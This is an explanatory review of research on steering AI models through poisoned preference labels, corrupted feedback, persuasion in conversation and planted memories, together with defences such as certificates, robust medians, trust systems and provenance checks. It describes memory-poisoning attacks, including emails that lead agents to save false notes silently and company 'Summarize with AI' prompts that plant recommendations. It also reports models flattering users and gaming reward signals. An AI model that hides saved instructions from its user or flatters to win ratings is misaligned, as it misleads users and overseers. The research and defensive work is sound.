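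The effect also carried over to a chatbot trained with the poisoned reward model. For one randomly chosen target, the chatbot originally gave the attacker's preferred answer less than 1% of the time. It did so 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped. The team ran the language-model experiment only once because training was expensive, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary between runs.

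This attacker has much more power than a voter, because they can search existing comparisons for the most useful ones to flip. A paid annotator's power is somewhere in between. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 people labelled the full collection of about 330,000 pairs that such data come from, so four of them could corrupt nearly 6% of it. Each annotator labelled about 4,700 pairs on average, and 0.3% of the collection is about 1,000 pairs. One dishonest annotator would therefore have enough labels, but might not be given the most useful pairs to flip.

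Some training uses no preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) can score a model's answers by fixed rules, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. An attacker then has no votes to corrupt. But such rules can't measure whether people find an answer friendly or useful, which is what companies collect votes to learn.

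### Learners that ask while they train

In *online* training from human feedback, the learner requests new comparisons as it improves. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, studies an attacker who can intercept and change this feedback. The learner compares each new behaviour with a fixed reference. The attacker leaves comparisons involving the target behaviour alone and changes the others to make the new behaviour look worthless.

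As in Jun and colleagues' attack on bandits, the learner soon avoids the alternatives, so the attacker has fewer comparisons to change. Yang and colleagues prove that the learner ends up close to the target policy, and they give an upper limit on the number of changes. In their simulation, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid earned the most by moving right and the least by moving down, but under attack it learned to move down everywhere.

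The experiment is very different from a language model, and the guarantees require huge amounts of feedback. With the values used to test a more robust version of the learner, the paper's formula gives about 8 trillion comparisons for each move the learner asks about, which only a simulation could supply. The attacker also has to intercept other people's answers, which an ordinary voter cannot do.

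### When a model trains on its own selected outputs

Votes can have a cumulative effect if a company uses them to choose which of a model's outputs will train the next version. Wei and Zhang (2025) studied this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*. In each round, users choose among many samples from the current model, and the next model learns to imitate the chosen ones. A fraction φ of the choices comes from malicious users.

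Let p(x) be the current probability of output x, r(x) the score that honest users give it, and m(x) the score that malicious users act on. If users choose from a very large number of samples, the next probability is

p(x) × [(1 − φ)e^(r(x))/E(e^r) + φe^(m(x))/E(e^m)]

where E is the average over the current model's outputs. An output becomes more common if the bracket is greater than 1.

Wei and Zhang prove that the model still moves towards what honest users want if e^r and e^m have a positive covariance, meaning that both groups tend to favour the same outputs. With a negative covariance, this guarantee disappears. Losing the guarantee does not mean that the attack succeeds, as a model with only two kinds of output shows. Suppose honest users are three times as likely to choose a given A output as a given B output, and malicious users have the reverse preference. If the model starts with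 equal numbers of each, the formula leads to these long-run results:

| Malicious share of choices | Long-run share of A outputs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% |

In the music service, even a small share of fake picks shifts the long-run estimate. But in the language model, the honest majority's choices compound from one version to the next, and malicious users have no lasting effect until they make more than a quarter of the choices.

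An attacker can do more damage by choosing which preference labels to flip than by flipping them at random. In Wei and Zhang's experiments, a model generated small pictures, and simulated users preferred some categories, such as aeroplanes, to others. The attacker flipped 20% of the labels. When the attacker calculated which ones to flip, later versions of the model produced mostly the least popular categories. With random flips, the model still produced a reasonable number of pictures from popular categories, although the results varied between runs. The calculated attack probably worked better because it could target the most influential comparisons.

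Adding real pictures to each round of training pulled the model back towards the mix of categories in the real data. It did not restore the categories users preferred, because the real pictures contained no information about those preferences. Wei and Zhang did not test language models, and their proofs assume that each round of training finds the best possible model.

### The GPT-4o update

A model can also drift because honest votes reward the wrong thing. The best-known example is OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users may enjoy a flattering answer when they read it and distrust it later, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

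OpenAI later explained in more detail that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together these changes, including the new reward based on users' ratings, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The balance between two rewards can tip suddenly. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.8, while the users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w, the flattering answer wins when

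0.8 + 0.9w > 1 + 0.3w

which happens once w exceeds one third. A small increase in the weight can therefore reverse which answer training favours, even if users vote exactly as before.

OpenAI's small trial with users measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The trial could not easily reveal that people were rewarding flattery, because it relied on some of the same reactions that had encouraged it. None of the company's release checks tested for flattery. OpenAI has not published how much more the model flattered people or how much of the change came from the votes. The episode therefore shows that such drift can reach users, but not how strongly votes cause it.

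Han and colleagues at Meta trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions (hearts), and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users. The middle weight increased reactions by 9.7%, and the highest by 28%. If about 0.1% of answers received a heart before, a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The chatbot gained these hearts by adopting a more positive and bubbly tone. The highest weight also lowered the helpfulness score more than the middle one did. When the team pushed this training too far, the model began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract hearts.

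After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let some users try new versions early, and announce even minor updates. These changes address drift across many conversations, but they would be less likely to catch a false answer to one obscure question, because a tester would have to ask that question.

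### Attacks on deployed systems

Companies have reported hostile users, but there is much less public evidence about whether such users have steered a model. The most detailed data come from BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, classed about 30% of participants' conversations as adversarial or toxic. This was a rough measure, based on how many messages an automatic safety filter flagged, and many of these people may have been testing or insulting the chatbot rather than trying to change its training.

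People in these conversations voted less often, liking 1.5% of the chatbot's messages compared with 2.6% in ordinary conversations. Votes were also noisy in general. When Xu and colleagues asked independent reviewers to check messages users had marked as nonsensical, they judged 53% to be good. A malicious downvote would therefore be hard to tell from an ordinary disagreement or mistake. The feedback was still useful, as reviewers approved of 90% of the messages users liked and 82.5% of those that received no vote.

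Meta's researchers also considered deliberate sabotage. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) notes that some members of the public try to teach chatbots bad behaviour, and *BlenderBot 3* (2022) tests ways to give less weight to feedback from these "trolls". For the later assistant, Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, but they kept adversarial examples in the data for the Love reward model. They relied on the separate safety reward to counteract those examples. That reward penalises unsafe answers, so it might not penalise a false fact that looks harmless.

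None of this work documents an outsider using votes to give a deployed model a belief of their choosing. Hillel and colleagues reported their attack to major providers and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that these safeguards work. When GPT-4o's tone changed on a service with 500 million weekly users, OpenAI still took about two days to decide that something was wrong. A false answer on a subject few people ask about could go unnoticed for much longer.

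## Can an assistant be steered through its conversation and memory, without retraining?

People who try to steer a model with votes have to wait for the company to train a new version. But an assistant also works out what its user wants from the current conversation, without any change to its parameters. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that people who ask for changes to an answer usually want one they will like better, so their follow-up messages are indirect evidence of their preferences. Many assistants also save notes, such as "prefers short answers", and read them in later conversations.

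The state is then text. It consists of the conversation so far and any notes the assistant has loaded, and the update rule adds the next token (a word or part of a word) to the end:

x(t+1) = x(t) followed by the new token

Either the user or the model supplies the token. No step size limits how much one message can change the assistant's behaviour. With a step size of η = 0.1, an attacker needed 113 fake picks to move the music service's score from 2 to −2. If the service were a chatbot, the message "I've gone off A, so play me B from now on" could reverse its recommendations at once. The message stops working when the conversation ends, unless the assistant saves it as a note. Even a saved note usually affects only one user.

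### Which outputs a prompt can produce

In 2023, researchers began to ask which outputs a prompt can reach. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) studied whether someone could steer a chatbot to any meaning by choosing the right prompts. They define a meaning as a set of equivalent sentences, so all the ways of saying "the listener prefers B" count as one target.

A chatbot samples its answers, and the usual formula gives every token a probability above zero, so it could produce any sentence after any prompt, though the chance may be tiny. For example, a sentence of ten tokens that each have a 1% chance has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Soatto and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, among meaningful sentences, suitable prompts can make the chatbot almost certain to reach the target. The proof assumes that the model is well trained in a specific mathematical sense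 and that the person writing the prompts has as much time and memory as they need.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. For each passage, they looked for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before it, would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

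| Target token | Share of cases where the search found a prompt |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | Over 97% on all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | At least 85% on all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the most to the least likely | 46% on Falcon-7b |

A prompt of four tokens or fewer was enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the tokens the search could reach, unlikely ones did not need noticeably longer prompts than likely ones. A low initial probability is therefore little protection against an attacker who can search for prompts.

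These figures are inner bounds, so a better search might raise the 46%. Bhargava and colleagues also prove an outer bound for a single self-attention layer, the part of a model where tokens exchange information. They calculate what the layer would produce from the passage alone and measure the part perpendicular to the target. If that part is larger than kγ for any token in the passage, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. Here γ depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the largest permitted size of the vectors that represent the prompt. The bound rules out fewer outputs as prompts get longer. A complete model has many such layers with other operations between them, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular word is out of reach.

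*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field, including methods that steer a model by editing its parameters or internal activity instead of its prompt.

### Whether ordinary requests are enough

Even if some special prompt works, a user's plain requests may not work reliably. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) developed a sampling test for this reliability. They choose a measurable property of the output, such as its length, and a set of requests. A value of that property is reachable from a given opening prompt if at least one request in the set produces it. The value belongs to the controllable set if requests can produce it from nearly all opening prompts, which in their experiments meant at least 90%.

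The method needs no knowledge of the model's internals. Suppose we sort the possible outputs into N bins and send m random requests. If requests land in a certain bin with probability at least p, the chance of missing it every time is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one such bin is then at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, we need

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With ten bins and both p and δ at 5%, 104 requests are enough. The tester then repeats this from many random opening prompts and keeps only the bins that were reachable from all of them. If the first step gave the right bins for each opening, a bin that is reachable from fewer than 90% of openings has less than a 0.25% chance of being kept after 57 openings.

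In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked a model for stories with a given formality score between 0 and 1. Another model scored each story, and an automatic reply gave the requested score and the actual one. Each conversation lasted up to five turns. They also tested other properties of text and images.

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formality, no examples in the request | SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B | None covered the whole range |
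| Formality, five examples | Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B | Both covered the whole range by the fifth turn |
| Formality, five examples | SmolLM3-3B | Did not cover the whole range |
| Even or odd number, length of text | Gemma3-4B | Almost always as requested |
| Number of objects in a picture, 0 to 20 | FLUX-s, the best image model | Typical error of 3.5 objects |
| Colour saturation of a picture | Image models | Not controllable |

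A model can cover the whole range without doing what it is told, for example by writing formal stories when asked for informal ones and the reverse. Of the three models, Qwen3-4B followed requests for formality most closely, with a typical error of 0.09 when it had examples. Without examples, even a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for stories of random formality. Models also overshot when the reply stated exactly how far off they were. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, so these results on small models may understate what the leading systems can do.

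### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Bhargava and colleagues found most of their likely targets reachable, while Cheng and colleagues conclude that models are rarely controllable even on simple tasks. The results differ mainly because the teams allowed different inputs and set different requirements for how often those inputs had to work. Bhargava and colleagues controlled only a single token. They needed one successful prompt for each passage, which could be a meaningless string, and they could use the model's internals to find it. Cheng and colleagues used ordinary requests, measured a whole story or picture, and required success from nearly every opening.

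Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ different prompts of ten tokens. If only a few of them produce a certain word, a guided search may find one, but random requests almost certainly won't. The sampling method is designed to ignore outputs that random requests produce with probability below p, so its guarantee is of little use for predicting what an attacker could achieve by searching for unusual prompts. Cheng and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds only for the chosen requests and openings.

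An assistant can therefore be easy for an attacker to exploit even if its user finds it hard to adjust. A user may fail to get the right tone after five attempts, while an attacker may need to steer only one token, such as the "B" in an answer to "Which song should I play?"

### From outputs to views

An assistant believes, in any useful sense, that the listener prefers B only if it gives that answer to differently worded questions and chooses B when making a playlist. A single answer of "B" doesn't show this. The music service stores its belief as a number, but researchers have to infer a language model's views from what it writes and does.

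Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views before and after they debated another model or read long texts. They also gave the models tasks in which each action implied a view. The debates were about moral dilemmas and whether to answer certain unsafe requests, and the texts were about politics. The table shows the percentage of views and actions that changed.

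| Model | Stated view, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated view, after reading | Action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

When the other model used a specified persuasion technique instead of debating freely, GPT-5 changed its stated view in up to 72.7% of cases. Stated views mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The debate figures may be higher than they would be for typical questions, because the team selected unsafe requests that one model had answered and the other had refused.

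The reading results suggest that a model's views can change without a direct argument. When Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most relevant to each political question, the shifts did not consistently shrink. A filter that detects only arguments about a subject could therefore miss text that changes the model's view of it. This part of the study covered only two models and ten questions.

Users can have a similar effect by arguing. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined 300 conversations between ten models and simulated users. The model took the same position on the first and fifth turns in only 31.5% of them. In 44%, its position didn't match the user's at the start but did by the end. Most shifts were from neutral to one side rather than reversals of a firm opinion. Models that talk to each other also tend to converge. In *Seeing the Forest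 for the Trees* (2026), models with assigned personas began 42% to 70% of their conversations in disagreement, and for every model except Gemma, most conversations ended in agreement.

An assistant may also adjust its answers to fit what it has inferred about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that a record of past conversations did not by itself make models echo a user's politics. When the record let a model infer those politics very accurately, its answers moved towards them by a quarter to half a point on the rating scale. Someone who planted false evidence of a user's politics might therefore change the answers that user gets, though probably only slightly.

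### How long a shift lasts

Geng and colleagues measured views immediately after each debate or text, so their results don't show how long the changes lasted. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested five persuasion tactics, such as appeals to authority or urgency, on three small models. They asked for each model's view again after eight unrelated questions and answers. The table shows the share of trials in which the model changed its view and still held the new one at the end.

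| Model | No tactic | Five tactics |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 52% | 63% to 69% |
| mistral-nemo-12b | 33% | 42% to 46% |
| llama-3.1-8b | 87% | 66% to 81% |

Most changes survived the interruption. With the tactics, about three-quarters of gpt-4.1-nano's changes lasted, as did about nine in ten of mistral-nemo's and nearly all of llama-3.1-8b's. But the tactics raised the rate at which models changed their views by at most 18 percentage points, and llama changed its view more often without them. Many of these changes may therefore have occurred because the small models' views were already unstable.

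Jeong and colleagues also found that, after reading a persuasive argument, an agent spent 56% longer on unrelated web research and visited 16.3% more sites than in the baseline condition. The models that were easiest to persuade did not reliably change their behaviour the most, so a change in stated views is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes.

The original argument was still in the conversation after the eight exchanges, and the model could read it each time it answered. Longer conversations may dilute such text, or its effect may settle at some level. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far models drifted from a user's stated goal, using GPT-4.1 as the standard. They fitted the formula

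change in drift from one turn to the next = a + b × (current drift)

If b is negative, drift settles around −a/b, much as the music service's score settles where σ(θ) = q. For Llama-3.1-8B, drift settled around 20.4 on the paper's scale, and two reminders of the goal lowered that level to 17.6. The conversations had only about ten turns, and a short, noisy series tends to give a negative estimate of b even if nothing is pulling the drift back, so these results are weak evidence about conversations that last for months.

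The subject of a conversation also affects how far a model drifts from its usual assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during simulated conversations and found only slight drift during coding and writing. The drift was much greater in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, although nobody was trying to cause it.

Deleting everything added to the state removes its influence completely, because the parameters never changed, but deleting only part of it may leave some influence behind. In an experiment described in *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers changed two sentences in an agent's description of itself, let the agent accumulate 50 memory items, and then restored the original description. The agent's answers stayed almost as far from the originals as they had been before the description was restored, probably because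 the memories were still there. Clearing the memories too made the model's input identical to the original.

### What assistants remember about their users

An assistant that talks to someone for months has to decide which of that person's earlier statements still hold. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The assistant must then choose the best answer for her from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

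All 25 models chose the outdated option more often than if their errors had been evenly spread. The best model got 52.8% of questions right, and ten did worse than random guessing. These scores understate how well assistants do on ordinary requests, because the team kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversation history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points.

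These results suggest that an attacker would do better to state a false preference outright than to hint at it for months, and that the assistant may keep acting on that preference after the user's later remarks have made it implausible. Li and colleagues did not test planted statements, so both points are inferences from how models handled true statements.

Quicker updating would help both honest users and attackers, as with a larger step size in the music service. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) found this trade-off in 2,400 sequences of conversations. Models that personalised strongly were poor at resisting drift, while those that kept closer to the facts missed users' real changes of mind.

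Written profiles can keep preferences from getting lost in long conversations. In *LikeBench* (2025), models rewrote a short summary of the user's preferences after every turn. This raised GPT-5's likability score by about 3% and Claude Sonnet 4's by about 2%, but did not help the other models. Such a summary also gives an attacker a small, influential piece of text to target.

### Planted memories in laboratory tests

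*Memory poisoning* means getting false facts, preferences or instructions into an assistant's saved notes. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who interacts with the assistant once and cannot read or edit its memory. The attacker wants the assistant to give a chosen response whenever someone later asks about a certain subject, such as health. The attacker has full access to the assistant's language model, which is realistic for downloadable models but not for most commercial ones.

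The attack works only if the assistant retrieves the planted record and then follows it. On the MemoryOS memory system, the assistant retrieved the record 46.5% of the time and gave the attacker's chosen response in 76.6% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. On MemGPT, another memory system, the overall rate was 18.1%. The effect also weakened as memories accumulated. The assistant retrieved the record for 61% of the first questions on the subject, but for only 35% of the first fifty. An attack prepared for one size of model failed completely on two other sizes from the same family, although preparing it on two sizes at once made it work on both.

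Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, studied an attacker with much less access. The attacker sends one email to someone whose AI agent reads their inbox. The attacker can practise on an imitation of such an agent, but has no other contact with the real one and doesn't know which model it uses. The attack, called MemGhost, succeeds only if the agent saves a false note to its memory, its visible reply doesn't reveal this, and the note affects its behaviour in a later session. The notes included false facts and false preferences.

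| Model inside the agent | Agent checks email on a schedule | User asks the agent to check email |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

These rates come from 56 test cases that the team had not used to develop the attack. Emails that simply told the agent to silently save something never succeeded against either model. The attack also worked on two other agent programs and with a different kind of memory store.

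Hiding the attack from the user was sometimes harder than getting the false note saved. When the user asked it to check email, an agent using MiniMax-M2.5 saved the note in 98% of cases, but its reply concealed this in only 21%, because the model tended to show its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues point out that users may therefore find such attacks harder to notice when agents show less of their work. Agents also sometimes ignored a false note about computer security when it became relevant.

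The MemGhost and InjecMEM percentages aren't directly comparable, because the two attacks had different aims and definitions of success. Both teams ran their attacks in test systems, so neither result shows how often anyone attacks real users this way.

### Product preferences planted by real companies

Companies appear to be trying to influence assistants' memories outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reported that some websites have "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Besides requesting a summary, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may later treat it as the user's own preference.

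Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained whole passages of advertising copy. Website owners can add such buttons with free tools advertised as a way to get a site into assistants' memories.

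This method requires less skill than the laboratory attacks, but the user has to click. Neither the user's tastes nor the model changes, so a company that looked only at its training data would find nothing wrong. The user can delete the note if they think to look for it.

Microsoft counted attempts but gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed. It says the attempts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical.

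## How can a designer limit what an attacker can reach, and at what cost?

A designer needs a limit that holds for every attacker within stated bounds. Researchers call a proved limit of this kind a *certificate*. The enclosures that Sosnin and colleagues compute are certificates, but only for data that arrive in a fixed order. Bose and colleagues built a certificate for an attacker who sees everything the learner has done so far and uses it to choose each input.

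### A certificate against adaptive attackers

In their model, each incoming item is the attacker's with probability ε, and the attacker wants the highest possible long-run average of a loss ℓ(θ), which measures how bad it is for the learner to be in state θ. Nobody can check every strategy, so Bose and colleagues introduce a function λ that gives each state a number. They prove that, whichever λ the designer picks, no attacker can push the average loss above the largest value of

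ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over all states θ and all permitted inputs. Here θ′ is the next state, and E averages over the honest data and over whether the attacker gets a turn.

This bound holds because the distribution of states settles in the long run, so λ has the same average before and after an update, and the last two terms cancel on average. The average of the whole expression is therefore the average loss, which can't exceed the expression's maximum. Mathematicians call this relationship between finding the worst attack and finding the best λ *duality*. Any λ gives an upper limit on the average loss an attack can cause, and the best λ gives the lowest such limit.

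Suppose the music service estimates a song's average rating by m ← m + η(u − m), with η = 0.1. Honest ratings average 3 stars with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker with ε = 0.05 can send anything from 1 to 5. Write x for the estimate minus 3 and z for the fake rating minus 3, and let the loss be x². With λ = 0, the limit is the largest possible loss, which is 4 and tells the designer nothing. With λ = Ax², the expression is quadratic in x and z, because the update is linear. The best choice is A = 6.26, which gives

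−0.1891x² + 0.0563xz + 0.0031z² + 0.0595

This is largest at z = 2 and x = 0.3 (or with both signs reversed), where it equals 0.089.

| Situation | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.053 |
| Attacker always sends five stars | 0.070 |
| Attacker always pushes the estimate further from 3, on whichever side it already is | about 0.08 |
| Certified limit for any attacker | 0.089 |

The limit is close to what a simple adaptive attacker achieves, so little room remains for a cleverer one.

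For mean estimation in many dimensions, a quadratic λ still keeps the problem manageable, because the search for the best coefficients is convex and a computer can solve it reliably. Linear classifiers are harder because the learner updates only when it gets an item wrong or nearly wrong, so each item has a switch that is either on or off. Bose and colleagues treat the attacker's switch as two separate cases and let the honest items' switches take any value between off and on, which gives a valid but looser limit.

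They tested the classifier certificate on three image collections, with between 1% and 5% of the data poisoned. A ready-made network turned each image into 30 features, and the online learner trained only a linear classifier on them. Three kinds of attack, including label flips, all caused less loss than the certificate allowed. They then used HelpSteer, a public collection of chatbot answers scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. An older language model, BERT, converted the text into fixed features, and the learner fitted a linear reward model to 30 of them. Settings chosen with the help of the certificate had lower certified limits on loss than poorly chosen ones, which were also vulnerable to actual attacks. The certificate doesn't cover a reward model that retrains all its layers, or a chatbot trained with one.

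In a third test, on mean estimation in 20 dimensions, the defence was to add random noise to each update. Bose and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the error. This is surprising, because in a linear update like the one above, independent noise should increase the squared error whether or not anyone is attacking.

The image certificates also limit the average error on ordinary data. An attacker who wants one false answer on an obscure subject could succeed while hardly changing that average. The designer can certify a specific subject instead, but has to identify that subject in advance. Because the limit applies to a long-run average, a short burst of fake votes can temporarily do more harm than the certified figure.

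### Smaller steps and a pull towards a default

Bose and colleagues use their certificate to choose a learner's settings, minimising its ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certified limit. The same calculation for the song rating shows how the step size affects that loss, the certified limit, and how slowly the estimate follows a real change of taste.

| Step size η | Squared error without attack | Certified limit | Updates to cover half of a real change |
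|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.089 | 7 |
| 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 69 |

Smaller steps lower both errors, but no step size brings the certified limit below 0.01. An attacker with 5% of the ratings who always sends five stars shifts the long-run estimate by 0.1 stars, and the square of that is 0.01. To lower the limit further, the designer has to reduce the attacker's share or narrow the range of ratings the service accepts.

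Regularisation pulls the estimate towards a default value. If the update becomes m ← m + η(u − m − σ(m − 3)), the estimate settles at 3 plus the average deviation from 3 divided by 1 + σ. With σ = 0.25, every deviation shrinks by a fifth, including the attacker's contribution. For a song that honest listeners rate 4.5, an attacker with 5% of the ratings could lower the estimate by 0.175 stars without regularisation and by 0.14 with it. But even with no attacker, regularisation would lower the estimate to 4.2, an error of 0.3 stars. It distorts accurate estimates of unusual tastes the most, because they are far from the default.

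### Medians, trimmed averages and influence caps

Many defences replace the average with a statistic that is less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median, which is the middle rating, or a trimmed average, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings first. Suppose 90% of listeners give a jazz song 2 stars and 10% give it 5. The average is 2.3, while the median and an average trimmed by 10% at each end are 2. That is the right answer if the 10% were fake accounts, but if they were jazz fans, the score doesn't reflect their ratings at all, and the service can't tell which they were from the ratings alone. A service that keeps a separate profile for each listener can still learn the fans' tastes, but one that uses a single shared score or reward model can't.

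A median also gives up accuracy when some raters are better than others. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves that a learner using the median keeps losing accuracy at a steady rate, even with honest raters, because it never gives full weight to the most accurate rater.

And a median offers no protection when most of an item's raters are hostile. If nobody has rated a song, one fake account sets its median. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore require that removing any one voter changes any score by at most L. F attackers can then move a score by at most F × L. Neither the average nor the median satisfies this, but a *regularised median* does. It chooses the score s that minimises

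s²/(2L) + the sum of |s − s_n| over all voters n

where s_n is voter n's score. The first term pulls the result towards 0. Each voter pulls it towards their own score with the same fixed strength, however extreme that score is. The table shows the results when scores run from −3 to 3.

| Votes on an item | Ordinary median | L = 1 | L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fake vote of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 honest votes of 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
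| 5 honest votes of 3, 4 fake votes of −3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 30 honest votes of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 honest votes of 3, 10 fake votes of −3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

An item needs 3/L honest votes of 3 to earn a score of 3. Lowering L from 1 to 0.1 makes each fake vote a tenth as strong, but raises the number of honest votes needed from 3 to 30. The cap is worst for obscure items, since a song that five people love stays near zero.

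Allouah and colleagues also describe a capped average, which limits how far any score can lie from the regularised median and loosens that limit as more people vote. Once enough people vote, it equals the ordinary average. With scores between −3 and 3 and L = 0.1, this is guaranteed from 240 voters onwards. Their full voting method recovers preferences that all voters share, even when each voter rates only a few items on their own scale. They conjecture that no method with such a cap can guarantee the same for preferences that only a majority shares.

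A designer can apply the cap to shared scores but not to each person's own profile. This would limit how much people can influence strangers' recommendations, but not how much they can influence their own. Sharma and colleagues measured both kinds of influence.

### Deciding whose data counts

An influence cap of L per account does little against somebody who can open a thousand accounts. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos, handles this. Users start with full trust if they confirm an email address from a domain where outsiders can't easily open many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's. They can also vouch for others. A hijacked account with full trust can vouch for any number of fake accounts, but the trust it gives them adds up to at most that of four fully trusted users.

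Accounts without trust can still vote, but on each video they share an allowance of two votes plus a tenth of the trusted users' votes. If 20 fully trusted users have compared a video publicly, a thousand fake accounts would share four votes, or 0.004 each. On a video that no trusted user has compared, they would share two. Tournesol sets L at 0.1, so two votes can move the internal score by at most 0.2 when the site combines users' scores, or about 20 points on the public scale from −100 to 100. A newcomer without trust still gets a full vote on a video that few other untrusted accounts have compared. But if a thousand genuine newcomers compared the same video, they would share the same allowance, and each would have almost no influence.

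Tournesol also combines votes by taking roughly the 20th percentile instead of the median, to favour videos that nearly everyone finds good. If a quarter of a video's raters dislike it and the rest love it, the 20th percentile falls among the votes of those who dislike it. This suits a site that wants consensus, but it gives a hostile minority more power to hold a video down than to push one up.

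The system has run since September 2023, with over 10,000 users and 190,000 comparisons. The evidence that it resists attack comes from proofs and from simulations in which hostile users gave the opposite of the honest majority's scores. Tighter caps worked better when many users were hostile but were less accurate when most were trustworthy. The deployment shows that people can use such a system at this scale, but not how well it resists a determined attacker.

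A service can also give extra weight to data from people it has chosen itself, such as a paid panel. Suppose the panel supplies half the weight in the music service's estimate of how often listeners pick A. This halves the range that an attacker can reach, but it helps only if the panel's tastes resemble those of other listeners. If honest users pick A 88% of the time and the panel picks it 70% of the time, the estimate is 79% even without an attacker. That error of 9 percentage points is about twice the 4.4 points by which an attacker with 5% of the choices could lower the original estimate.

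### Approving memories and reversing updates

When an assistant's state is text, one saved sentence can reverse its view of the user, so step sizes and medians don't apply. The designer can instead restrict which text enters the state, for example by storing each note's *provenance* (where it came from) and letting only the user's own messages create preferences. This would block a false preference that arrives by email, as in the MemGhost attack, as long as the agent labels the source correctly. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found are harder to block, because their instructions arrive where the user normally types. The assistant would need to know that a link had filled in the prompt.

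Asking the user to approve each note covers both cases, but it interrupts people, and those who see many requests may stop reading them. A strict rule about sources also loses useful information, such as a message from a user's doctor about a new diet. An assistant could save ordinary facts without asking and request approval only when a note would change what it recommends or whom it trusts, but it would have to identify those notes correctly.

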